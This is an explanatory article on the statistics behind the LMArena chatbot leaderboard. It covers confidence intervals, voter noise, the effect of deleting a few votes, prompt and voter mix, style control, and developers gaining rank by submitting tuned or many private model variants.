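| 25 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 6,400 |
| 7 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 103,000 |
| 1 | 930,000 |

Carbon and Argon are 7 points apart, and each would need about 19,000 votes for a gap of that size to count as more than chance. Carbon has 4,262. Even with 19,000 votes each, the test would miss a true gap of exactly 7 points about half the time, because the measured gap would fall below 7. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 39,000 votes each. Arena can't practically confirm the one-point differences among the models ranked seventh to tenth, because it would need nearly a million votes for each model, and developers would probably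 have replaced all of them by then.

Separating two models takes fewer votes if they battle each other directly. Detecting a 7-point gap takes about 9,500 votes if every battle is between the two, compared with 38,000 in total if each model faces other opponents. But battles between one pair add little information about the other models on the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that picks whichever pair would shrink the confidence intervals most. Picking pairs at random took 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings.

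### Many votes from one person

These calculations, like the fit, assume that votes are independent. But if one voter always likes long answers, their tenth vote reveals less about other people's preferences than a new voter's first vote. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about bootstrap intervals in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

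The usual correction multiplies the variance of a rating by a factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes each person casts on battles involving the model, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With five votes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The interval becomes 18% wider, so ± 10 would become ± 12.

The size of the effect on Arena is unknown, but it is probably modest for most models. By January 2024, users had cast fewer than three votes each on average, and those votes covered 50 models. Even someone who votes 100 times sees each model only about twice if 100 models are in rotation. The effect would be larger for new models that Arena shows more often, and for models that attract a small group of devoted voters.

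Statisticians can account for repeated voting by resampling whole voters rather than individual votes in the bootstrap, or by summing each voter's influence on the ratings before computing the sandwich variance estimate. Both methods require knowing who cast each vote. The example distributed with LMArena's ranking package uses only the names of the two models and the result of each battle, so its intervals can't account for repeated voting.

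### Careless voters

Some people vote without reading the responses. If they choose at random, they favour no model but pull every win probability towards 50%, which makes the gaps smaller. If one vote in five is random, a true gap of 25 points appears as 20, and a gap of 400 appears as 272. Collecting more votes does not correct this, because the confidence interval only narrows around the understated gap.

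Chiang and colleagues have some evidence of this kind of shrinkage. They asked graduate students at Berkeley, serving as experts, to judge a sample of battles again without knowing which models had written the answers, and to check facts with a search engine. Arena's voters had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of the sampled battles, a gap of 254 points. The two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%, or 370 and 329 points. Random votes would produce the same difference if they made up 15 to 21% of the total. But Chiang and colleagues mostly attribute the difference to ordinary mistakes and to factual errors that voters overlooked, so careful voters may have contributed to the shrinkage too.

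Individual votes agreed with an expert's 73 to 83% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about taste and would remain even if voters took more care.

One remedy is to find careless voters and delete their votes. Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flagged people whose choices were too unusual to be chance. They tested this on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the 25 bad voters and wrongly flagged one normal voter. The bad voters it missed behaved normally some of the time. The filter Arena introduced in 2025 has a similar purpose.

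A gentler remedy is to give unreliable voters less weight, as Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose. Their model gives every voter r a reliability q between 0 and 1. With probability q the voter judges according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and otherwise the voter flips a coin:

P(r prefers A to B) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × ½

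The computer alternates between two steps until the results settle. First, it uses the current ratings and reliabilities to estimate how likely each vote is to be a real judgement. Then it updates the ratings and reliabilities, weighting each vote by that likelihood. Suppose a voter has a reliability of 0.8 and the ratings give A a 76% chance of beating B. A vote for A has an 86% chance of being a real judgement and a vote for B has a 66% chance, so the surprising vote counts for less.

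Aczel and colleagues report that this method gives more robust rankings than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on several sets of human judgements, including more than 100,000 comparisons of language models. Two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation. The method would be harder to use on Arena, where the typical visitor casts too few votes for their reliability to be estimated well. It could also mistake unusual taste for carelessness, because a poet who consistently prefers the model most people dislike would look much like someone voting at random.

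### Many comparisons at once

A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so among 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss even if the method works perfectly. Likewise, if the top ten models were all equally good, about two of their 45 pairs would still show a statistically significant gap by chance.

The ordinary test works for a reader who chose two models before looking at the leaderboard, but someone who scans the table for interesting gaps needs a stricter one. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, this makes the margin of error on each difference about 1.66 times as large. Neon's 12-point lead over Opus 4.7 no longer counts as established, because it would need to be 16 points. Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 still counts, because it exceeds the required 22.

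Chiang and colleagues note that a ranking technically requires a correction of this kind, because a model's rank depends on all the ratings. Their corrected intervals have a 95% probability of simultaneously containing every model's true strength. They found these intervals overly cautious and published both the corrected and uncorrected intervals. The half-widths on Arena's current leaderboard match the uncorrected formula.

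The intervals also leave out changes in the prompt mix, and the luck a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best.

### Removing a handful of votes

To change which model ranked first in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, Huang and colleagues had to remove only two votes, or 0.003%. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Without these losses, it moved past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. They also showed the two battles to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated both votes as untypical of what users would prefer.

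Trying every possible pair of votes would have meant fitting the ratings 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two models from a single fit. For a model whose battles have predicted win probabilities p, deleting one vote changes its rating by roughly:

174 × (predicted score − actual score) / (sum of p(1 − p) over its battles)

Upsets have the most influence on the ratings because their results differ most from the predictions. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, its predicted and actual scores differ by 0.95, compared with 0.5 in an even match. The method deletes the votes that most support the leader's advantage, then fits the ratings again to check that the order changes. Every change it reports is therefore real, although it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order. The check takes less than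 three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, where several models can share first place. They counted how many votes they had to delete to add a model to the leading group or remove one from it.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Deletions that change first place | Deletions that change the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
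| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

MT-bench is the sturdiest, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so the leading ones may be further apart in rating.

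This sensitivity differs from sampling error. A confidence interval describes how much a rating would vary across repeated random samples of votes, while Huang and colleagues look for the most damaging deletions in one fixed set. A random deletion would almost never remove those votes. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100.

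The two measures also respond differently to more data. Suppose A beats B in 51% of their battles. That lead could easily be chance over a hundred battles, but almost certainly not over a million. In both cases, deleting 2% of the battles, all of them A's wins, makes the record even.

The percentages look especially alarming because they are shares of all votes, including those from battles that have almost nothing to do with first place. By the influence formula, deleting about 85 of Carbon's wins would erase its 7-point lead over Argon. That is 2% of Carbon's votes but only 0.001% of the 9.2 million on the leaderboard. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 passed even the corrected test, yet about 300 deletions would erase it. That is 0.003% of all votes, the same percentage as in Huang and colleagues' headline result. A lead that so few deletions could erase therefore does not have to be due to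 chance, but a similarly small number of bad votes, from careless visitors or people trying to rig the result, could decide a close race.

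## How does the gap depend on the prompts and the voters?

A rating gap is an average over whatever prompts people happened to type, so it can change when the prompts change, even if both models stay the same. Suppose voters split evenly between models A and B on 90% of prompts, and A wins 90% of the battles on the other 10%, which are about spreadsheets. A's overall score is then:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%

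This gives A a lead of 28 points, although its lead on spreadsheet prompts alone is 382. If more people start asking about spreadsheets, the overall lead grows:

| Share of spreadsheet prompts | A's overall score | A's overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 28 |
| 30% | 62% | 85 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 100% | 90% | 382 |

If 30% of the prompts involve spreadsheets instead of 10%, A's lead is three times as large, though neither model has changed. A is far better for someone who works with spreadsheets all day but no better for someone who never uses them, so the overall lead doesn't reflect A's advantage for either of them.

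The same arithmetic applies to voters. If nine voters in ten have no preference and the tenth picks A's answers 90% of the time, A also leads by 28 points. Its lead would grow if more voters like the tenth joined the site.

### What the fit estimates when strengths vary

The Bradley-Terry formula could be exactly right for every single prompt and still be wrong for the mix. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, start from this case. They give each model a separate rating for each prompt and point out that the win rate averaged over prompts no longer follows the Bradley-Terry curve. The ordinary fit then finds the single set of ratings that comes closest, by minimising the average of this quantity over pairs of models and prompts:

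−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Here p is the true win probability on a particular prompt, and q is the probability that the single ratings imply. At the minimum, each model's predicted total score equals its actual total, as in the earlier three-model example, but that total depends on which opponents the model faced.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of all prompts are about code and half about fiction. Model G, a generalist, has a rating of 1,000 on both. Model S, a specialist, has 1,300 on code and 700 on fiction. If G and S meet directly, each wins half the battles. If they meet other opponents instead, the comparison depends on how strong those opponents are:

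| Opponent's rating on both kinds | G's score | S's score | Implied lead of S over G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 84.9% | 73.5% | −123 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1,300 | 15.1% | 26.5% | +123 |

The specialist looks worse against weak opponents, because it still loses half of the fiction battles despite winning almost every code battle. It looks better when opponents are strong, because it stays competitive on code while the generalist does poorly on everything.

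Arena's weights reduce this problem by estimating what the result would have been if opponents had been drawn evenly. But Arena keeps adding new models and retiring old ones, so a specialist could gain on a generalist just because the average opponent got stronger.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which order the fit produces in such cases. They studied chatbot training on human preferences, which often uses the same formula to score answers. They call anything that affects a vote but is missing from the fit "hidden context", which on a leaderboard includes the prompt and the voter.

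They prove that, with unlimited votes on evenly drawn pairs, the fit ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, a quantity named after an old voting rule:

Borda count of A = the average, over all opponents, of the probability that voters prefer A

This average can rank two models in the opposite order from their direct battles. Suppose that on 60% of prompts everyone prefers A to B and B to C. On the other 40%, A fails completely, so everyone prefers B to C and C to A.

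| Pair | Actual wins in 100 | Wins the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 42.4 |
| A against C | 60 | 77.6 |
| B against C | 100 | 82.4 |

A wins most of its battles against each rival, but its average score is 60% and B's is 70%, so the fit puts B 53 points ahead of A. Without C on the leaderboard, A would lead B by 70 points. One extra model among 427 would hardly matter, but even in a large pool, the gap between two models reflects their results against everyone, which may differ from their results against each other.

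The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant leaves each of 80 students 1 unit worse off and each of the other 20 students 20 units better off. The net benefit is 320 units, but the answer loses 80% of the votes.

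The fit does recover the order of average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every alternative, independently of the others. A specialist model breaks that condition, because its quality varies much more between prompts than a generalist's does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, so collecting more votes of the same kind would not solve the problem. They don't see this as purely a defect, since a method that gave more weight to stronger preferences could give a small group of extreme voters too much power.

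### Votes from ordinary chats

Arena changed its prompt mix in May 2026, when it began to count votes from battles that start as ordinary chats. It had been collecting such votes since March. It planned to add the earlier ones gradually over the following month, and warned that scores might shift slightly as a result.

The main benefit was a meaningful increase in votes per day, which narrows the confidence intervals. But the prompts in these battles are longer and harder, include earlier conversation, and more often give detailed instructions.

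To correct the two biases in these battles, towards the left-hand answer and towards the company behind the earlier turns, the fit adds a bonus for each to the rating gap. (In ordinary battles, Frick and colleagues had found minimal bias between left and right.) The formula then uses an adjusted gap:

adjusted gap = rating gap + left-hand bonus + same-company bonus

The computer estimates the bonuses together with the ratings. For example, if the left-hand bonus were 20 points and two models were equal, the one on the left would score 52.9% and the one on the right 47.1%, and the bonus would account for the difference.

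The same-company bias probably threatened the rankings more than the left-hand bias did. If Arena places models on the left and right at random, a left-hand advantage helps all of them about equally, but a same-company advantage favours companies whose models people already like to chat with. The same-company advantage may exist because an answer in a familiar style fits better with the rest of the conversation. Correcting for it with a single bonus shared by all companies may not remove the bias completely, since some companies' models probably have more recognisable styles than others.

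Neither term corrects for the change in prompts, and it isn't obvious that anything should, because longer conversations may well be closer to how people use chatbots. But the change makes old and new models harder to compare, because a model released after May has votes only from the new mix, while an older one has many votes from before. If models A and B are even in ordinary battles but A wins 55% of those that start as chats, A leads by 12 points when a third of their votes come from chats. That is as large as Gemini 4 Neon's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 in IT之家's table.

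An Elo-style method would adapt to the new mix of prompts automatically, as Arena explains in a post on extensions of its formula. But such ratings never converge. Fitting all votes at once produces ratings that do, but only to an average over old and new prompts.

### Languages and topics

Since Arena's language and topic categories have no common zero, the table compares them by how far Gemini 4 Carbon led four other models on 22 November 2026, according to the Arena pages for all prompts, for creative writing and for Russian:

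| Carbon's lead over | All prompts | Creative writing | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | −3 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| Muse Wonder | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | −7 | 31 |

Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 points overall and by 31 in Russian, but trails it by 7 in creative writing, where Fable 5.2 ranks first.

That reversal could easily be chance. Creative writing accounts for about 16% of all votes on the leaderboard. If the same share holds for these two models, Carbon has roughly 700 creative-writing votes and Fable 5.2 roughly 850, and the margin of error on the difference between their ratings is about 35 points. The category ratings therefore aren't precise enough to show which model is better at fiction, or even that the gap there differs from the overall one.

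A better-measured pair shows that the gap can really differ between topics. Meta's Muse Wonder leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 5 points overall but trails it by 30 in creative writing. A few days earlier, Arena had counted 12,696 votes for Muse Wonder and 15,793 for Opus 5.5, so by the same estimate the half-width in creative writing is about 20 points. Opus 5.5's lead there is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for a reader who chose to compare these two models before seeing the scores.

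Readers can use the categories to adjust a gap to their own needs. Carbon's overall score against Fable 5.2 is 53.6%, and its score in creative writing is 49.0%. With creative writing at 16% of prompts, Carbon must score about 54.5% on the rest. For a novelist whose prompts are 80% creative writing, the expected score is:

0.8 × 49.0% + 0.2 × 54.5% = 50.1%

So the novelist has no reason to prefer either model, though the wide margin of error in the category rating carries over to this estimate.

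Ratings are much less precise for languages with fewer votes. In December 2025, Arena's French category had 52,096 votes for 178 models. The top-ranked model, from Baidu, had a rating of 1,503 ± 47 based on only 179 votes, with a rank spread of 1 to 38. Narrowing every model's interval to ± 10 would have taken about eight times as many votes. Unless the French ratings showed a very large difference, a French reader would probably have done better to rely on the overall leaderboard, which is precise but based mostly on votes in other languages.

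### A leaderboard for each prompt

Narrow topics receive few votes. Requests for SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would take around a million votes across all topics.

Their alternative, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, trains a language model to predict the ratings from the text of the prompt. They take an existing model and replace the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs a number for each model on the leaderboard. They then train it on past prompts and votes so that the numbers predict which model won. Because the system learns from votes on similar prompts, it can produce a ranking for a prompt that nobody has typed before. It can also combine its predictions for a group of prompts into one ranking, even if those prompts have no votes. This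 ranking stabilises after 100 to 250 prompts.

Frick and colleagues trained versions of Prompt-to-Leaderboard in different sizes on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models, and tested them on 41,507 other votes. They compared the predictions with those of the ordinary leaderboard and with treating every outcome as equally likely. The ordinary leaderboard predicted votes better than equal odds did, and the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times that margin.

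This result is less surprising when models are closely matched. Knowing that one model has a 53.6% chance of winning reduces the prediction error, as defined above, by only about 0.4% compared with a coin flip. Almost any useful information about the prompt would reduce it more. The result still confirms that a single rating leaves out much of what determines a vote. For example, the trained system predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be substantially better than an early version of GPT-4o at arithmetic and substantially worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

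The researchers also used the system as a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. In January 2025 they entered four routers on Arena as if they were ordinary models, each choosing among 34 existing models, and collected 8,616 votes. All four beat the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206. The highest-rated router scored 1,389, 25 points above Gemini's 1,364. When each system was scored on its worst category, the router led by 51 points. The 25-point lead probably overstates the router's advantage slightly, because it is the best result of four, and Frick and colleagues thought it was partly luck. But a router writes no answers of its own, so its advantage came entirely from different models being best on different prompts. It often sent mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Gemini-exp-1206.

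One version of the system also uses "both are bad" votes to give the ratings a fixed zero. It adds an imaginary bad model to each battle, with a strength of 1 on a scale where the two real models have strengths a and b:

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

Stronger models then get fewer such votes, and a rating measures absolute quality, not only quality relative to other models. However, the zero point would shift if voters became harsher, as they did in 2023 and 2024.

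### Grouping prompts by which models win

Categories such as "mathematics" group prompts by subject, but two mathematics questions may need very different abilities. One might ask for a definition and another for a long derivation. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, form groups partly from the results of comparisons instead. Each group has its own Bradley-Terry ratings, and a prompt can belong partly to several groups:

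P(A beats B on this prompt) = sum over groups of (membership × P(A beats B in that group))

The computer alternates between two steps. It first fits each group's ratings, giving more weight to prompts that belong strongly to the group. It then increases each prompt's membership in groups whose ratings explain the prompt's results and whose other prompts have similar wording. For a new prompt, it estimates the memberships from the prompt's text and the result of one comparison between two models' answers.

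Wu and colleagues tested the method on three collections of benchmark results, turning the scores of different models on the same question into wins and losses. They measured how much each method reduced the prediction error compared with one rating per model. Averaged over the three collections, with 30 groups, the reductions were:

| What the method knows about a new prompt | Groups from wording alone | Groups from wording and results |
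|---|---|---|
| Its text | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Its text and one comparison | 8.1% | 26.1% |

The headline advantage of 18 percentage points is in the bottom row. Without a comparison on the new prompt, the better groups give an advantage of only one point. This limits their use for choosing a model in advance, because a new prompt has no comparisons yet.

The method also beat human-assigned subject labels by 17.6 points on three question sets, but again it used one comparison per question and the labels did not. The labels barely improved on a single overall rating, and on MMLU, a large exam with 57 subjects, they made the predictions worse. A question's subject, such as law or chemistry, is evidently a poor guide to which model will answer it best.

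These tests used benchmark scores, which are more consistent than human votes. A single Arena vote on a prompt is probably less informative, because another voter might have chosen differently.

### Who votes

Arena knows much more about its prompts than about its voters. It reports users in 150 countries, according to *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Messenger Bot, but that doesn't show whether the voters resemble the public. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like to try new models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison similarly described the site as home to "a large community of model enthusiasts" (Willison (2025)). Arena's audience has grown a great deal since then, and the votes from ordinary chats may come from people with more everyday needs.

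The language categories give some indirect evidence. In November 2026, Russian had 1,006,195 votes, or 11% of the total. That is 19 times as many as French had eleven months earlier, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Russian-speaking voters therefore have considerable influence on the overall ratings, while French-speaking voters have very little.

Reweighting can correct for a difference like this because Arena labels each prompt's language, but correcting for voters' age, occupation or taste requires data on those traits. Finding out whether Arena's gaps hold for a particular group requires votes from that group.

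In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 people who work in advertising and marketing make 11,012 blind comparisons of short campaign ideas and insights that 16 models had written for 100 brands. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, to leading models of spring 2025. Even so, the top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time, a gap of about 78 points on Arena's scale.

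The professionals' order was also very different from Arena's. For campaign ideas, the professionals ranked Llama 3.1 405B among the top three models and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the bottom with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Arena's creative-writing list of November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 61st, the two listed versions of Llama 3.1 405B are 240th and 248th, and the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 362nd.

The task may explain the difference as much as the voters do. Ideas had to be under 50 words, which leaves a stronger model little room to show its ability, and a brand campaign is quite different from a short story. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it changed the prompts and the voters together. Its participants were also volunteers, and the company that ran it, Springboards.ai, works in this field.

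Voters from different countries disagreed somewhat, even though everyone in the study judged the same kinds of prompts. Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, while British and Australian participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat and ranked o3 lower. Bhat and colleagues found that the ranking did not change significantly with age or gender. They advise caution about the rankings within subgroups because most of the gaps were small.

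An organisation whose users or tasks are unusual can run its own blind battles between the two or three models it is considering. If its users prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 decisive votes give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Detecting a preference as slight as Carbon's 53.6% over Fable 5.2 would take about 1,500 votes.

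## How much of a gap comes from style, selection and manipulation?

A model can gain votes by presenting its answers better, even if their content is no better. In the summer of 2024, people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked near the top of Arena while the Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. To address this, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings.

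### How style control works

Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry fit, much like the left-hand bonus for battles that begin as ordinary chats:

adjusted gap = rating gap + length bonus + list bonus + header bonus + bold bonus

Each bonus is a coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two answers in that feature. LMSYS measures length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and counts the other three features. It uses relative differences:

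(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then standardises the differences, so that one unit is one standard deviation, and estimates the coefficients together with the ratings. The table shows the bonus, in points, for a difference of one standard deviation.

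| Feature | Coefficient | Rating points | Coefficient if the fit leaves out length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length affects votes far more than other style features do. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation gets 56% of the decisive votes. Formatting seems to matter more when the fit doesn't control for length, mostly because longer answers tend to contain more lists and headers.

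With all four terms in the fit, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. An earlier Interconnects newsletter article, *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, described the distinctive style of lists and line breaks in GPT-4o-mini's battles. It also reported that Claude refused requests slightly too often, which style control does not measure.

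Style control changes what a rating gap predicts. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points in the ordinary fit, and its answers are typically longer by one standard deviation. If style control attributes 43 of those points to length, the remaining gap of 7 implies that A would win 51% of the time when both models' answers have the same length and formatting. Voters still see A's longer answers, so they prefer A about 57% of the time.

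Arena had made style control its default by August 2025, when it exempted its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. The November 2026 text ratings are therefore presumably style-controlled, as are the win probabilities calculated from them. Arena also publishes text ratings without style control.

### What the correction gets wrong

LMSYS warns that length and quality can have a common cause. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer gets longer and is also more likely to be correct. Style control may then attribute to length some votes that people cast because the answer was right, which would make the model's adjusted rating too low.

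The opposite error occurs with features that the fit leaves out, such as tone. In a later experiment, Arena had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of 100 points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, so part of the difference may come from better models being more cheerful. But the fit does account for the models, and when Arena added tone and emoji to it, Grok-3 still fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

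Flattery is harder to correct for. Arena told the Gemini model to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's tone, so its judgments could not show whether a friendly answer was agreeing with something false. An answer can also flatter a user in a neutral tone.

### Evidence from a French leaderboard

The French government runs a leaderboard, Compar:IA, that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.) They measured only the text visible when people voted, and added readability, sentence structure and vocabulary to the usual style features.

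Their main measure of vocabulary is the average share of distinct words across every stretch of 50 consecutive words. Dividing distinct words by total words for the whole answer would penalise long answers, because words repeat more as a text goes on.

The table gives the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, with all the features in the fit at once:

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Rating points |
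|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 14 |
| Headers | +6.8% | 11 |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | 4 |

Length has a much smaller effect here than in LMSYS's fit, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference in length instead of the relative one and include more features that overlap with length. Length also matters more when answers are short. A one-standard-deviation difference raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones.

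Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single message, but by only 3.1% when they had sent several. The effect of vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. However, users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard has a simpler correction for length and formatting. In July 2026, this moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

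There is no sign that style control makes the rankings a better measure of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises models' results on many tests. For the 38 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.717 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.703 with the formatting correction and 0.635 with the full correction. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the 38 models did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

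One possible reason is that good models also format their answers more. Models' average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated with their uncorrected ratings at 0.60. This could be because formatting is part of a good answer, or because it wins votes regardless of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing both rankings side by side and running experiments that change an answer's formatting without changing its content.

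A reader can compare the gap between any two models on Arena with and without style control. If the gap barely changes, length and formatting probably don't explain it. If it changes a lot, the two models present their answers differently, and it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of that difference is useful to users.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Developers can also adapt a model to the voters. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were confused because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

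The model on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version that Meta had customised to do well with human voters, and it differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the site as a separate model.

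The experimental version's rating may have accurately measured how much voters liked it, but people mistook it for the rating of a different model. Tone was probably part of the experimental version's appeal, since it was among the models that fell when Arena corrected for tone and emoji.

### The best of 27 variants

Meta had tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in March 2025, just before the launch of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. A developer could see its models' private scores and publish only the best one. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. Many of the researchers, including the lead authors, work for Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks.

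Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose Arena rates 27 identical variants, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±10 points, which means a standard error of 10/1.96, or 5.1 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed values is on average 2.0 standard errors above their mean, so the winner looks about 10 points better than it is.

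| Equally good variants | Average luck of the best at ± 10 | Average luck of the best at ± 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 27 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

The first few extra variants add the most luck, and going from 27 to 50 adds little. But 10 points is still more than the 7 that separated first and second place in November 2026. The published confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of error because it is calculated as if the winning variant had been the only one.

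Singh and colleagues describe a much larger effect. In one passage, they report that the best score in their simulations rose by about 100 points with 10 variants, and in another, by about 50 points with 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, objects that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues set arbitrarily. Arena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 11.5 in the table.

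Luck alone cannot produce gains of 50 or 100 points at Arena's usual precision, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and Arena again measures each to ± 10, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 22 points above the average variant. About 18 of those points would be a real advantage with voters, and fewer than 5 would be luck.

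Arena argues that the 18 points are not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the variant that wins on Arena is also best for other purposes. But a developer with 27 candidates can choose the one that best suits Arena's voters, which a competitor with one candidate cannot do. If the two developers' models are equally good on average, the first developer still leads by 18 points even when luck no longer affects the ratings.

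Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21, so a difference of 17 points is well within chance, as Arena pointed out. But a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from a chance difference. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference slightly too large to be plausible as chance, which suggests that voters really preferred one of them.

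### Unequal data and retired models

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data about what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

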